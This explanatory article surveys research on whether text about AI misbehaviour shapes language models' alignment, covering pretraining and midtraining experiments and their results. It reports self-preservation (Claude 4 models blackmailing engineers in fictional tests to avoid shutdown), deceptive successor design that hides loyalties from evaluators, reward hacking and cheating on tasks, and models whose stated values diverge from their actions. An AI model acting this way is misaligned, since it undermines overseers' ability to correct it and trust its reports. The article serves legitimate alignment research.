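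The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* describes AI systems escaping human control, and critics complained that writing such scenarios might make them come true. The project replied in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* that the later stages of training shape a model's values much more than internet text does. It noted that Hu and colleagues had made the documents far more prominent than any essay would be, and that the effects mostly went away. It called one more story "a drop in the ocean" and said companies could remove such text from their training data if the danger proved real.

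Forecasts about AI can also affect events through people who read them and act on them. *Examples of self-fulfilling prophecies in AI alignment* claims that the essay *Situational Awareness* probably helped bring about Project Stargate, a plan for large AI data centres. This is an opinion in a forum post, and it is hard to say what would have happened without the essay.

### Four models with different reading

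In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of ordinary text by training four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens (word fragments). One learned from ordinary web text, and another from the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two learned from ordinary text plus artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems face high-stakes choices. The AI always chose badly in one model's documents and always chose well in the other's.

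The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions with two possible answers. In one, based on a passage from *AI 2027*, the model has to design its successor. It either makes the successor faithful to the developers' goals, or makes it loyal to the model's own values and hides this from evaluators. The artificial documents covered situations like those in the questions drawn from articles, but not like those in the questions drawn from textbooks.

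| Training text | Misaligned answers, article questions | Misaligned answers, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary, with AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

One more essay about AI may have little effect, but removing the whole body of writing about AI lowered misaligned answers by 14 points on the article questions. Adding examples of AI behaving well lowered them further. Adding examples of AI behaving badly had little effect, perhaps because ordinary text already contains plenty of them. The AI in those bad examples always misbehaves, but the model trained on them did so about half of the time. The documents were self-fulfilling without being accurate, like the rumour that raises a bank's withdrawals but not to the predicted figure.

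All four models then went through the same further training. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers, the model that had read ordinary text still gave misaligned answers to 34% of the article questions, while the one that had read about well-behaved AI gave 9%. The model with extra bad examples ended up better aligned than the one with ordinary text, which the theory of self-fulfilling misalignment does not predict. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that knows bad behaviour well may be easier to train out of it.

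The models are small by current standards, and the researchers had the resources for only one training run of each. The later training mostly targeted misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, and did little to address deception or power-seeking. The study is therefore a weak test of AI Futures' claim that later training outweighs the effect of text seen early in training. Choosing between two written options is also different from acting badly when given the chance.

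### Does the effect last?

OpenAI repeated part of the experiment on a larger model in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026). Its researchers took a model about the size of o4-mini that had finished its initial training. They trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' good documents, another on 230,000 of the bad ones, and a third on neither. They then trained all three to reason through mathematics and coding problems, without any safety training that might have hidden the effect.

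On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller. In more realistic conversations, the model trained on text about good AI and the one trained on text about bad AI mostly scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the one trained on neither. On one benchmark, the model trained on text about bad AI behaved better than the one trained on text about good AI. On agentic tasks, such as coding problems that the models could pass only by cheating, their average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI's researchers suggest that training on text about misbehaviour of any kind may make the issue more prominent to a model, so that it then learns good conduct more easily. They add that other documents, or more of them, might work better.

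*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tests how easily later training undoes what models have learned from documents. The models in the study assign ships to trade routes. Some first read 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, and others read about dispatchers who maximise profit. All the models then trained on 8,192 examples in which the fair choice was also the profitable one, so the examples fitted either motive.

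When the two motives later conflicted, the version of the largest model trained on text about the charter followed it 90% of the time, and the version trained on text about profit chose profit 92% of the time. After the researchers replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with ones that favoured the opposite motive, charter-following fell from 90% to 13% and profit-seeking fell from 92% to 46%.

After the model had switched to profit, its answers in conversation still described the charter's rules correctly, endorsed them and expressed a preference for them over profit about as often as the answers of the model that obeyed them. If someone had asked it to predict its own next assignment from its stated motives, the prediction would usually have been wrong. Interviewing a model may therefore be a poor way to forecast its behaviour, although the researchers did not ask for predictions of particular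 choices.

The charter documents also helped less with rules that did not appear in the later examples. The largest model followed two such rules 53% of the time after reading about the charter, compared with 19% for a model that had read unrelated text. The benefit shrank when the researchers removed worked examples of these rules from the documents and left only descriptions.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a similar gap between what models say and what they do. Earlier research had shown that models which learn to reward hack can become misaligned in other ways, and that telling them during this training that hacking is acceptable prevents the wider misalignment. Jose and Stastny tried to get the same protection by training models on documents that describe reward hacking as acceptable. The models came to describe it favourably, but still became broadly misaligned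 after learning to do it. They conclude that documents can predictably add new associations but do not easily override old ones. If this holds more widely, publishing many reassuring predictions about AI would have the least effect on models that have already learned the opposite.

Anthropic reports a more lasting effect. Its Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute this mainly to gaps in safety training. They argue that in situations this training doesn't cover, the model acts the way its pretraining text led it to expect an AI in a dramatic story to act. They trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, which states the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, and on stories about AI systems behaving admirably. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to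 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail, and the improvements from such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

The developer tested its own models in fictional scenarios, so the result needs independent confirmation. The documents described the character of one named model and the reasons behind its values, while those OpenAI tried were stories about AI systems in general. OpenAI's models also had no safety training to reinforce the stories. Whether a model treats a description as about itself may matter. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the scenario gave the AI some other name.
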